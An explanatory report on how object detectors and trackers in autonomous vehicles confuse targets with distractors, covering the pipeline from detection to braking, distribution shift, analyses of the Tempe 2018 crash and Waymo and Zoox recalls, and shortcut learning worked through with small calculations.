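# Target confusion in learned object detectors for autonomous vehicles under distribution shift

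## Which object should the vehicle react to, and what counts as picking the wrong one?

A car that drives itself, or that brakes for an inattentive driver, has to track what is on the road ahead, and much of that information comes from cameras. A neural network called an object detector takes each camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "bus", "traffic light") and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network learns what these objects look like during training, when an algorithm adjusts it until its boxes agree with those that people drew by hand on many thousands of images. In most systems, the software that plans and brakes then works from the list of boxes without using the image again.

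Only a few of the objects on that list matter at any one moment. The object that the vehicle ought to react to is the target. Anything else that can draw the system's response, whether a second object, a marking or a patch of wall, is a distractor. Target confusion is an error in which the system's box, track or reaction goes to something other than the target. The name is a description and not an established technical term, and no single field studies the whole of it. Researchers work on parts of it under these names:

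- spurious correlation: a cue that goes with a label in the training data but not in general
- adversarial patches: printed or projected patterns that someone has optimised to make a network err
- phantom attacks: flat pictures of objects that trigger a reaction meant for the real thing
- tracker hijacking: attacks that pull the record of an object away from that object
- out-of-distribution detection: scoring an input by how unlike the training data it is
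- corner cases and robustness testing: the study of rare or degraded driving conditions

### From camera to brake

Suppose a bus at a stop has an advertisement on its side with a life-size photograph of a woman. Next to the photograph, a man at the kerb is about to step into the road as a car approaches at 40 km/h. The man is the target and the photograph is the distractor.

*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) shows off-the-shelf detectors putting "person" boxes on people pictured on a billboard and in a bus advertisement. The paper is mainly about attacks on driver-assistance systems through printed advertisements, and it gives example images but no rates, so the error is real but its frequency is unknown.

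The first layers of the detector turn the camera's grid of pixels into a coarser grid of features, which are numbers that describe the patterns around each position. Confusion starts at this stage because a printed head and a real head produce much the same features.

The detector next generates candidate boxes. *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic procedure. At every position of the feature grid, the network scores a set of standard boxes of several sizes and shapes, keeps the best 6,000 or so, and shifts and stretches them to fit. After a first round of pruning, a second branch gives each remaining box a score for every class and refines its position again. The network is not limited to one box per object, so the man ends up with several boxes, and so does the woman in the photograph.

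A confidence threshold, commonly 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes, then removes the weak candidates. Raising the threshold may remove the photograph, but it may remove the man first, because he is half in shadow and turned sideways, while the advertiser chose a sharp, well-lit, frontal image of the woman.

To remove the duplicates, the software needs to measure how much two boxes overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area of the overlap divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For example, if two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the second box shifts another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33.

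Non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The detectors that Bodla and colleagues tested used a threshold of 0.3. Suppose the man stands partly in front of the photograph, so that the two "person" boxes lie 20 pixels apart, with an IoU of 0.33. If the photograph scores 0.9 and the man 0.8, NMS deletes the man's box as a duplicate, even though the network had detected him. Bodla and colleagues proposed lowering the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. In their simplest version, the man's score becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.33), or about 0.53, which is just enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 applied afterwards.

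So far the system has handled a single image. A tracker links the boxes from successive images into a record for each object, with a position and a velocity. It typically predicts where each known object will be in the new image and assigns it the new box that fits best. *Zeus* (2020), which describes a student-built car that twice won a collegiate self-driving competition, gives an example of the output: each tracked pedestrian has a position relative to the car and a velocity vector. In one test, the car first detected a pedestrian dummy from more than 40 metres away. Velocity also matters in the bus scene, where the tracker records the photograph as a person waiting while the bus stands still, and as a person moving along the road at the speed of a bus once the bus pulls out.

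The planner runs last and compares the tracks with the car's planned path. In a common arrangement, it calculates a safe speed for each object and uses the lowest. Here, the lowest should be the speed calculated for the man at the kerb, but whether it is depends on every earlier step.

### How different detectors arrive at a box

Convolutional detectors pass small learned filters over the image, so the features at each position depend mostly on nearby pixels. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces their history from two-stage detectors, which propose regions and then classify them as in the walk-through above, to one-stage detectors such as the YOLO series, which predict boxes and class scores at every grid position in a single step. The YOLO26 model has two outputs. The dense output handles duplicates the older way, making predictions at 8,400 positions and relying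 on NMS to remove the extras. The default output returns at most 300 boxes and skips NMS, because training matched each annotated object with a single prediction. The choice between two overlapping persons then happens inside the network and can't be calculated by hand. The paper also describes a gap in earlier YOLO training that is relevant to distant pedestrians. If an object was smaller than the grid spacing, its box could contain no grid point, and the network then learnt nothing from it. YOLO26 enlarges such boxes, but only while the training procedure picks the grid points.

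Transformer detectors treat the boxes as a set to be produced all at once. The model for this is DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced. A convolutional network first shrinks the image, typically by a factor of 32 in each direction. An encoder then mixes information across the whole grid through attention, an operation that gives each position a weighted sum of all positions. A decoder receives a fixed number of learned vectors, the object queries, which *MDETR* (2021), a later extension, likens to slots waiting for an object. Each query draws on the whole encoded image and on the other queries, and comes out as one box with either a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every annotated object with exactly one query, so as to make the total cost as low as possible:

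cost of a pair = − (probability of the correct class) + (penalty for a badly placed box)

The remaining queries learn to output "no object", so DETR doesn't need to remove duplicates. It did better than a strong convolutional detector on large objects and worse on small ones. For the bus scene, the important difference is that DETR can use the bus's windows and wheels when it scores the woman in the photograph. This context could lower her score, because it shows that she is part of a bus, or raise it, because people do stand next to buses.

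Both kinds are normally closed-set, meaning that they can only name the classes in their training data. An open-vocabulary detector takes a text prompt instead. One part of the network turns the word "person" into a vector, another produces a vector for each region of the image, and the similarity of the two becomes the region's score. In YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, the score is the inner product of the two vectors, rescaled and mapped to the range 0 to 1. Grounding DINO, a transformer model, uses the text earlier. In the implementation that *An Open and Comprehensive Pipeline for Unified Object Grounding and Detection* (2024) describes, the 900 image regions most similar to the prompt become the queries, the decoder attends to image and text in turn, and the model scores each finished box against every word. If the prompt describes one particular object, such as "the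 man at the kerb", *Grounding DINO* (2023) returns the box with the highest score, so it returns a box even when no such man is in the picture.

A grounding vision-language model (VLM) accepts images and responds to a request like "locate the person" by generating the coordinates of a box, one piece of text (a token) at a time. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared six detectors with five grounding VLMs small enough to run on a computer carried by a vehicle or robot. Two of the five produce a box only if they first output a special token that announces it. The other three output coordinates as ordinary text, whether or not the target is visible. Neither format includes a confidence score, so the vehicle can't discard boxes that score below a threshold.

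### What a benchmark score measures

Developers compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, such as persons, they sort all the "person" boxes from a test set by confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box reaches a set value, often 0.5, and no higher-scoring box has already been matched to that person. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all persons found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If the test set has three persons and the four sorted boxes are right, right, wrong and right, precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, which gives an average precision of about 0.92. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

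Scores on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, are also averaged over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Bodla and colleagues report that a detector called R-FCN scores 52.5 at an IoU of 0.5 but only 31.1 over the whole range. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 over the whole range.

mAP is useful, but it does not weight objects by their relevance to the vehicle. Missing the man at the kerb lowers the score as much as missing someone at a café table across the square, and detecting the photograph on the bus as a person counts as one false positive among thousands.

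### When the road differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, write the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. In covariate shift, only P(X) changes, so the same kinds of object look different. In semantic shift, both the labels and the inputs change, usually because something new has appeared. For road scenes, it helps to separate three forms.

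The first is changed appearance. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) gives changes in place, weather and time of day as examples, and a new camera has a similar effect. The man and the bus still belong to the same classes, but in fog at dusk they look little like anything in a training set recorded on sunny afternoons.

Li and colleagues mention the kangaroo as a new kind of object, absent from data from city streets. A closed-set detector has no correct label for a kangaroo, so it can only ignore the animal or label it as something else. Li and colleagues also have a category for known objects with features that the training set lacks, such as a car with a large bull bar.

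The third form, which includes the photograph, is a familiar object in an unfamiliar combination. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* gives the examples of a tree in the middle of the street, which is an unusual place, and a demonstration, which is an unusual quantity. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), a catalogue of difficult driving scenes, puts "people on a billboard" in the same group.

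Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that such lists collect scenes people find odd, while what a network handles poorly depends on its training set. One earlier list includes traffic jams as anomalies, yet the BMW and Daimler systems that take over driving from the human operate only in traffic jams. They therefore call an observation a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero, which means that fog is no longer a corner case once the training set contains enough foggy images.

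They note that, under their definition, a known object in a strange place behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is not a corner case at all if the model does not. A detector that ignores location will, as desired, recognise a tree in the street, but it will also recognise a photograph of someone on the side of a bus as a person. In a sense, it has generalised well. But the label "person" was meant to cover only people who can step into the road, and the pixels of a well-printed face don't show whether that is possible.

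### The forms of target confusion

Each form arises at a particular stage of the pipeline.

| Stage | Form | In the bus scene |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Omission: no box for the target | The list has no box for the man |
| Detector | Substitution: the box lands on the distractor | The only "person" box is on the photograph |
| Detector | Displacement: the box lands on neither | The "person" box covers the bus door |
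| Tracker | Identity switch: one object's record continues with another object | The man's track goes on with boxes from the photograph |
| Planner | Wrong governing object | Man and photograph both have tracks, and the car sets its speed by the photograph |

The three detector failures come from Liang and colleagues, who used an adversarial patch on a person's body as the distractor. They count a detection as a success if a box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person. If none does, a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch is a substitution, and any other box is a displacement. If there is no valid box, the failure is an omission. The scheme also applies to other distractors, with two reservations.

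Liang and colleagues used only images with exactly one person in them, but more outcomes are possible on a street. The detector may return a good box for the man and another for the photograph. By the definitions above, it has not failed on the target, but it has given the planner an extra pedestrian. Whether that becomes target confusion depends on which of the two the car reacts to. Omission starts as a missed detection and leads to confusion because the planner can then choose only from the remaining boxes.

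The other reservation is that the result depends on the IoU cut-off. A box 20 pixels to the side of the man has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as a displacement, although it covers half of him and would probably make the car brake. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, most of the boxes from one of the VLMs changed from successes to failures, even though the boxes themselves were the same.

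### Why a wrong box can be worse than none

Liang and colleagues argue that omission is the least dangerous of the three because it is the only one the rest of the system can detect, since the model returns nothing. A misplaced box looks like any other box, with a class and, in a detector, a high score. They consider substitution the worst because it makes the system's response depend on a real object that someone else may control.

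This is clearly right in their experiments, where every image contained a person and an empty output was therefore always wrong. On the road an empty output is usually correct, because most stretches of kerb have nobody on them. An omission is noticeable there only if something else indicates a person, such as a track from previous images or an echo from a laser scanner. The argument is strong again when a track already exists. If the man's box disappears for a few images, a typical tracker carries his record forward at its last known velocity, and the planner can stay cautious. If a box on the photograph replaces his, the tracker may match it to his track, leaving no gap to reveal the error.

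A misplaced box also corrupts whatever the software derives from it. A car with only a camera can estimate distance from the height of a box:

distance = focal length × real height / height of the box

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away is 85 pixels high in the image. If the detector draws a box half that high, software that estimates distance from box height will place the person 40 metres away. At 40 km/h, the car would reach the person in 1.8 seconds, but the software would calculate 3.6. Liang and colleagues warn of this kind of distortion because, in their tests, a substituted box took the size of the patch, which was never larger than the person.

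Omission is still dangerous, because a car that never detects the man will not brake for him. If the car detects him but places the box a little to his left, it may well brake and avoid hitting him.

### Three meanings of "salient"

Much of the literature attributes such errors to something in the scene being more salient than the target. "Salient" has at least three meanings, and they have conflicting implications.

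In everyday use, a salient object is one that catches the eye. Driving researchers measure this by recording where drivers look, and Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2023) call it attentive salience in *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss*. It covers whatever people tend to look at, whether or not it is important. *Looking at the Right Stuff* (2020) combines recorded gaze with labels for the contents of the scene to train a model of where a vehicle's attention should go.

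For target confusion, salience means how strongly something in the scene influences the network's output, whether or not it matters for driving. This can differ from how conspicuous it is to people, so a faint texture that no driver would notice can be highly salient while a bright poster has no effect.

The third meaning is relevance to the driver. A group at the University of California, San Diego, has used the word this way since *On Salience-Sensitive Sign Classification in Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning* (Greer, Isa and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a set of road signs labeled by whether each is informative for the vehicle's goals. *Salient Sign Detection in Safe Autonomous Driving* (Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, calls a sign salient if it could directly influence the vehicle's next decision with no other vehicles on the road. Even a large speed limit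 sign for a side street is not salient to a car passing the exit. This meaning is almost the reverse of influence on the network, because a sign that is salient in the San Diego sense is a target, while the object that most influences the network in target confusion is often the distractor.

Of the 30,566 traffic lights that the group labelled in the San Diego data, only 9,051, about 30 per cent, were salient. The rest were for other lanes, for turns the car was not making, or for the next junction. Even a detector with perfect boxes would therefore report more than two irrelevant lights for every relevant one. When the car's lane was unclear, human annotators could not tell which lights were relevant either. They marked the lights for both going straight and turning left as salient, because the right answer depended on the car's route, which the image did not show.

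Greer and colleagues then trained a transformer detector with a penalty four times as heavy for errors near salient lights. It found more salient lights than the same detector trained with the ordinary penalty, at comparable precision. The test images were a random tenth of the same San Diego collection, so the result is limited evidence of how the detector would perform on unfamiliar roads. The detector also still doesn't mark which lights are relevant. A later component has to pick the one that governs the car, using the lane and the planned route as well as the detected boxes.

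## Has this gone wrong on public roads?

In 2018, an automated car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected more than five seconds earlier. Other automated cars have driven between traffic cones into roadworks, or into the scene of a fire. It is hard to establish whether target confusion caused any of these incidents, because outsiders can usually see what a vehicle did but not the bounding boxes and object tracks its software was using. The Tempe crash is an exception because investigators obtained the software's record of the last seconds.

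### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had equipped with an experimental driving system was travelling at about 72 km/h on a road with street lighting. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to step in when the system failed, but the operator was looking down at where she had put her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h and killed her.

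The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar (a laser scanner) on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software merged their data into a list of objects and labelled each one a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

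The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, though the software could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, however, the software stopped using all of its earlier positions.

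In the crash, the label changed again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
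| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Follows the car's own lane |

Without earlier positions, the software could not calculate a velocity, so it usually predicted that an object with a new label would not move. If the label lasted until the next reading, the software again had a short history and also assumed the goal associated with that label. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the history was a tenth of a second long. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in that time, which was probably too little to contradict the assumption that bicycles follow their lane. The sensors had been detecting her for three seconds by then, long enough for a person walking at that pace to cover about 4 metres, but the software had discarded those earlier positions.

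None of the predicted paths crossed the car's until 1.5 seconds before impact. The software then treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds it predicted a collision, though partly by accident, because it mistook her for a bicycle travelling along the car's lane when she was walking across it.

The car still did not brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay out of concern about false alarms. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually.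 In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The limits also made the earlier predictions more important. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. If it had started braking then and the brakes had responded at once, it could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit, so a correct prediction at that moment might just have been early enough.

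In the Tempe crash, the software had a record of an object at the woman's position almost throughout, but the record described a vehicle or a bicycle moving along the next lane, and the car planned its path around that. No second object took her place, so in the terms of the bus scene this was neither an omission nor a substitution. It resembles an identity switch, except that the software kept restarting one person's record instead of continuing it with someone else. Strictly speaking, it was not target confusion, because the track stayed on the target and the errors were in the label and the predicted path.

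Some of the measurements came from the bicycle and some from the woman, so the bicycle may have acted as a distractor that pulled the label away from "pedestrian". The NTSB timeline can't show whether this happened because it doesn't include scores for the competing labels. "Pedestrian" may have been a close second each time, or it may have scored far lower. The investigators wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. That identifies what Uber had left out but doesn't explain how the software arrived at "vehicle".

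The crash is also weak evidence about camera-based detectors. In the timeline, the first label comes from radar and all later ones from lidar, and the woman is visible in the forward camera's recording only for about the last two seconds. Jaywalking pedestrians were common on the road, but the system's design did not account for them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians while the system was driving.

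Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and start emergency braking without delay. When the company simulated the crash with the September 2018 version, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about, and had made several changes at once, so the result does not show which change would have saved her.

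Volvo ran simulations too, because Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. In them, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the simulations excluded any failure of perception.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, and treated the software's errors as a risk Uber should have managed. That is a reasonable way to assign causes in an experimental programme with a human operator, but most of the vehicles in the 2026 cases had no one at the wheel.

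### Closed lanes and competing hazards

Waymo operates the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 of them, which was every car with its fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. Its notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Since Waymo owns all the cars, a recall of this kind is a software update.

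Waymo wrote that the cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", "failing to recognize the construction zone", or both.

These are quite different errors in terms of target confusion. If the car did not recognise the zone, it may have had no box for the cones or signs, which would be an omission, or it may have detected every cone but failed to infer that together they closed a lane. If it recognised the zone but gave priority to another hazard, perception may have worked well, and the planner chose the wrong governing object. The other hazard would be the distractor. Waymo did not say what the hazards were, so they may have been real dangers that the car was right to avoid, or things that it should have ignored.

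On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned roadworks. Waymo wrote that these cars did not recognise the signs, and mentioned no competing hazard. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closed lane next to theirs. Waymo gave both explanations only for these seven, again joined by "and/or". The Phoenix cars are therefore better candidates for omission and the Bay Area cars for a wrong governing object, but the descriptions are too short to classify any single car.

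The remedy covers both possibilities. In the 2 July version of its notice to NHTSA, Waymo described software that recognises construction zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned roadworks and give remote staff more ways to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June.

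California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after the problem recurred. The department cited three cars that had entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass police vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It noted that the latest incidents followed the corrective measures for those in May. Waymo filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company attributed the events to unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries.

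The problem returned after the June update, so the update did not remove the behaviour, but this doesn't show that Waymo had misjudged the cause. The update may have fixed the errors from April and May but left a different one that leads to the same result. Closed lanes can look very different from one site to the next, so a fix for the known examples may not work on a new layout.

Two other Waymo recalls show that not every such failure is an error of perception. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company wrote that on faster roads its cars might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping, which is an inadequate response to a hazard the car has detected.

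The cause of Waymo's school bus incidents is less clear. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. It mentioned in the same passage that its system has features to avoid holding up priority vehicles. That suggests the cars detected the bus correctly but were following two competing rules. But a car that no longer detected the flashing lights after stopping would behave the same way. Most of the known incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out why, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had improved the behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March.

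### Smoke and lost tracks

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. The recall followed a single event on 20 June, when an empty Zoox vehicle came upon a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not closed off with cones. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it out, and the emergency crew put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox released new software on 15 July.

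A vehicle should react to smoke itself, but smoke also hides or blurs whatever is behind it. The Zoox vehicle may have failed to detect the smoke, or it may have detected it and driven on because it could not make out the scene behind. Its sudden braking suggests that the software reacted to something at close range, but Zoox did not say what. A missing class for smoke is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zoox described the update as an improvement to its existing smoke detection.

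This looks more like missing an object whose appearance has changed than reacting to the wrong object. Still, it may matter beyond one small fleet. A week before the recall, the top US road-safety official spoke of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

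An earlier Zoox recall gives more detail about which stage failed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described a person lying on the ground right beside a vehicle that is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. In rare cases, the vehicle could set off without continuing to detect that person. Zoox called this a loss of tracking and wrote that it was highly unlikely in a moving vehicle. This is an omission that begins after the system has correctly detected the person.

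Waymo's other recall of November 2026 may involve something similar. One of its cars was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The tracker may have dropped the officer's record, or it may have kept the record while the planner stopped treating the last instruction as valid. The brief public account is consistent with either explanation. Waymo finished updating its cars to address the problem on 6 November.

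### What incident records can establish

None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 proves substitution, though all except the flooded lanes, where the car did detect the hazard, are compatible with some fault in finding or following the right object. The companies describe what the vehicle did, the danger and the remedy. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in both versions of its June notice. Zoox left it blank in July, after investigating the root cause for more than two weeks and discussing it with the regulator. The companies may well know much more than they have published.

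These cases are also an uneven sample. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses after a media report of one incident, and a school district in Austin documented 19 violations itself. Errors that nobody outside the company notices are less likely to become public. Errors involving harmless look-alikes are especially easy to miss, because there is usually no crash or police report when a car brakes briefly for a person on a poster or reads a sign on a billboard as a real one. None of the cases above involves such a look-alike, and the images of detectors boxing people in advertisements come from tests of off-the-shelf software, but this doesn't mean these errors are rare on the road. Uber's one-second braking delay shows that false alarms worried at least one developer enough to accept a serious risk of braking too late.

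The recalls also don't give a failure rate. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in April and May 2026, but Waymo's notice does not state how many zones its cars handled correctly in that period. Totals can be misleading without a rate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

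To show that a particular case was target confusion, investigators would have to publish records from each stage of the pipeline for the seconds before the event:

- every candidate box with its scores, including those that the confidence threshold and duplicate removal deleted
- each track, with the boxes that the tracker assigned to it
- the object that set the car's speed or path at each moment

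The NTSB published the labels, predicted paths and planned manoeuvres for the Tempe crash, far more than the recall notices contain. Publishing the candidate boxes as well would show whether a network had missed the target altogether or had detected it and then discarded it in favour of a higher-scoring neighbour.

Even complete records would show what happened but not why. To find the cause, investigators could rerun the same software on the recorded sensor data with the suspected distractor removed. If the box or the reaction then returned to the target, the distractor was probably responsible. They would also need to repeat the test with other parts of the scene of similar size removed instead, because an edited recording is unlike the training data and the network might be reacting to the edit. To find out whether distribution shift played a part, they would need the developer to disclose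 how many comparable scenes the training data contained.

The seven Bay Area cars would suit such a test well because Waymo could rerun their recordings without the other hazards it mentioned. If a car then stayed out of the closed lane, that would suggest its priorities had been wrong. If it still drove between the cones, that would suggest it had failed to recognise the zone.

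## Why does a detector learn to rely on the wrong cue?

Training adjusts a detector until its boxes match hand-drawn ones, regardless of which patterns in the image produce the match. If nearly every car in the training images stands on asphalt, the detector learns to treat asphalt as evidence of a car. This correlation is spurious, since a car on grass is still a car. A detector that relies on asphalt will do well on test images from the same source, where most cars also stand on asphalt, but may fail elsewhere.

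Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call this reliance on the wrong cue "shortcut learning" and argue that it underlies many of deep learning's known problems. They point to related issues in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, so it may not be unique to neural networks. A street scene contains many patterns that correlate with the presence of cars, and a network relies on some more than others.

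### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A sharp, frontal face is highly available. The contact between someone's shoes and the kerb may be just as predictive, but it is less available because it takes up only a few pixels.

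Researchers generated artificial data with two cues so that they could vary how well a cue predicted the label separately from how easy it was to extract. The core cue indicated the right label in 90 per cent of cases. The shortcut cue was right no more often than the core cue, but it was easier to extract. Each cue was a single number, which they multiplied by a strength and spread over 100 input values. Increasing the shortcut's strength made it easier to extract without changing how well it predicted the label.

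They trained small networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the two cues, including many in which the cues pointed to different labels. For each network, they calculated how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core cue. To get the network's bias, they subtracted the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier, because some use of the shortcut is correct when it carries information.

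When the shortcut and the core cue were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut, which was more available. When the shortcut was strong enough relative to the core cue, they relied more on it even though it was right less often. This bias toward the shortcut also grew with the number of layers in a test where the shortcut was right in 85 per cent of cases and 64 times as strong as the core cue.

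Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in simple images with a ratio of 4 instead of 64. Each image contained a circle and a square. The colour of each shape was a cue to the label, and a larger shape made its cue more available. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too much on the larger shape's colour even when it predicted the label less well than the smaller shape's colour. This matters for driving because road, sky and buildings cover most of a typical street image.

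They also tested classifiers on telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. The more often the background matched the bird in training, the more errors ResNet-18 made on birds in front of the wrong background. This effect was far larger than for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each reduced the errors. All three changes make the background less available, so the results support the explanation in fairly natural images too.

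### Two cues, step by step

The effect of a stronger cue is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a system calculates its score for "person" from two cues. The weak cue, feet on the ground, has the value 1 if it is present. The strong cue, a clear outline of head and shoulders, has the value 3. Every person in the training data shows both cues, and nothing else shows either. If the label y is 1 for a person and 0 otherwise, the cues have the values y and 3y, and both predict the label perfectly. The score is

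score = w₁ × y + w₂ × 3y

and training has to find weights w₁ and w₂ that make the score equal to y. Any pair with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 does this. The weights 1 and 0 use only the feet, 0 and 1/3 use only the outline, and there are infinitely many other solutions. The training data give no reason to choose one over another.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, determines how much weight each cue gets. With squared error, each step changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error times the value of its cue. The cues here have values 1 and 3, so w₂ always changes three times as much as w₁. Both weights start at zero. With a step size of 0.05, they are 0.05 and 0.15 after one step, and a person's score is 0.05 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.5. After a second step, they are 0.075 and 0.225, and the score is 0.75. As the score approaches 1, the weights approach 0.1 and 0.3.

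The feet then contribute 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the score, and the outline contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The outline is three times as strong but contributes nine times as much, because its strength increases both its weight and the value the weight multiplies.

In the earlier bus stop example, the man at the kerb is half in shadow and turned sideways, so his feet are visible but he has no clear outline. The system gives him a score of 0.1. The photograph on the bus has a clear outline but no feet on the ground, and it scores 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the system drops the man and accepts the photograph, a complete substitution, even though it made no errors on its training data.

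### What the linear example leaves out

In real data, cues do not always appear together. If one person in a hundred shows only the weak cue, the weights 0.1 and 0.3 no longer fit everyone, and only the weights 1 and 0 do. Gradient descent eventually reaches those weights, but with the same step size it halves the main error in about one step and then needs about 1,500 steps to halve the remaining error. The model therefore behaves for a long time almost as if the exception did not exist.

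With enough training, then, a linear model stops favouring the strong cue. This fits the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, where the cues often disagreed and linear models were close to optimal. They also prove that a linear network has no availability bias. This is consistent with the 0.1 and 0.9 above, because the proof concerns whether strengthening a cue changes the shape of the network's output, and in their linear model it changes only the overall size. For two equally predictive cues with strengths 1 and 3, their formula gives weights in the ratio 1 to 3.

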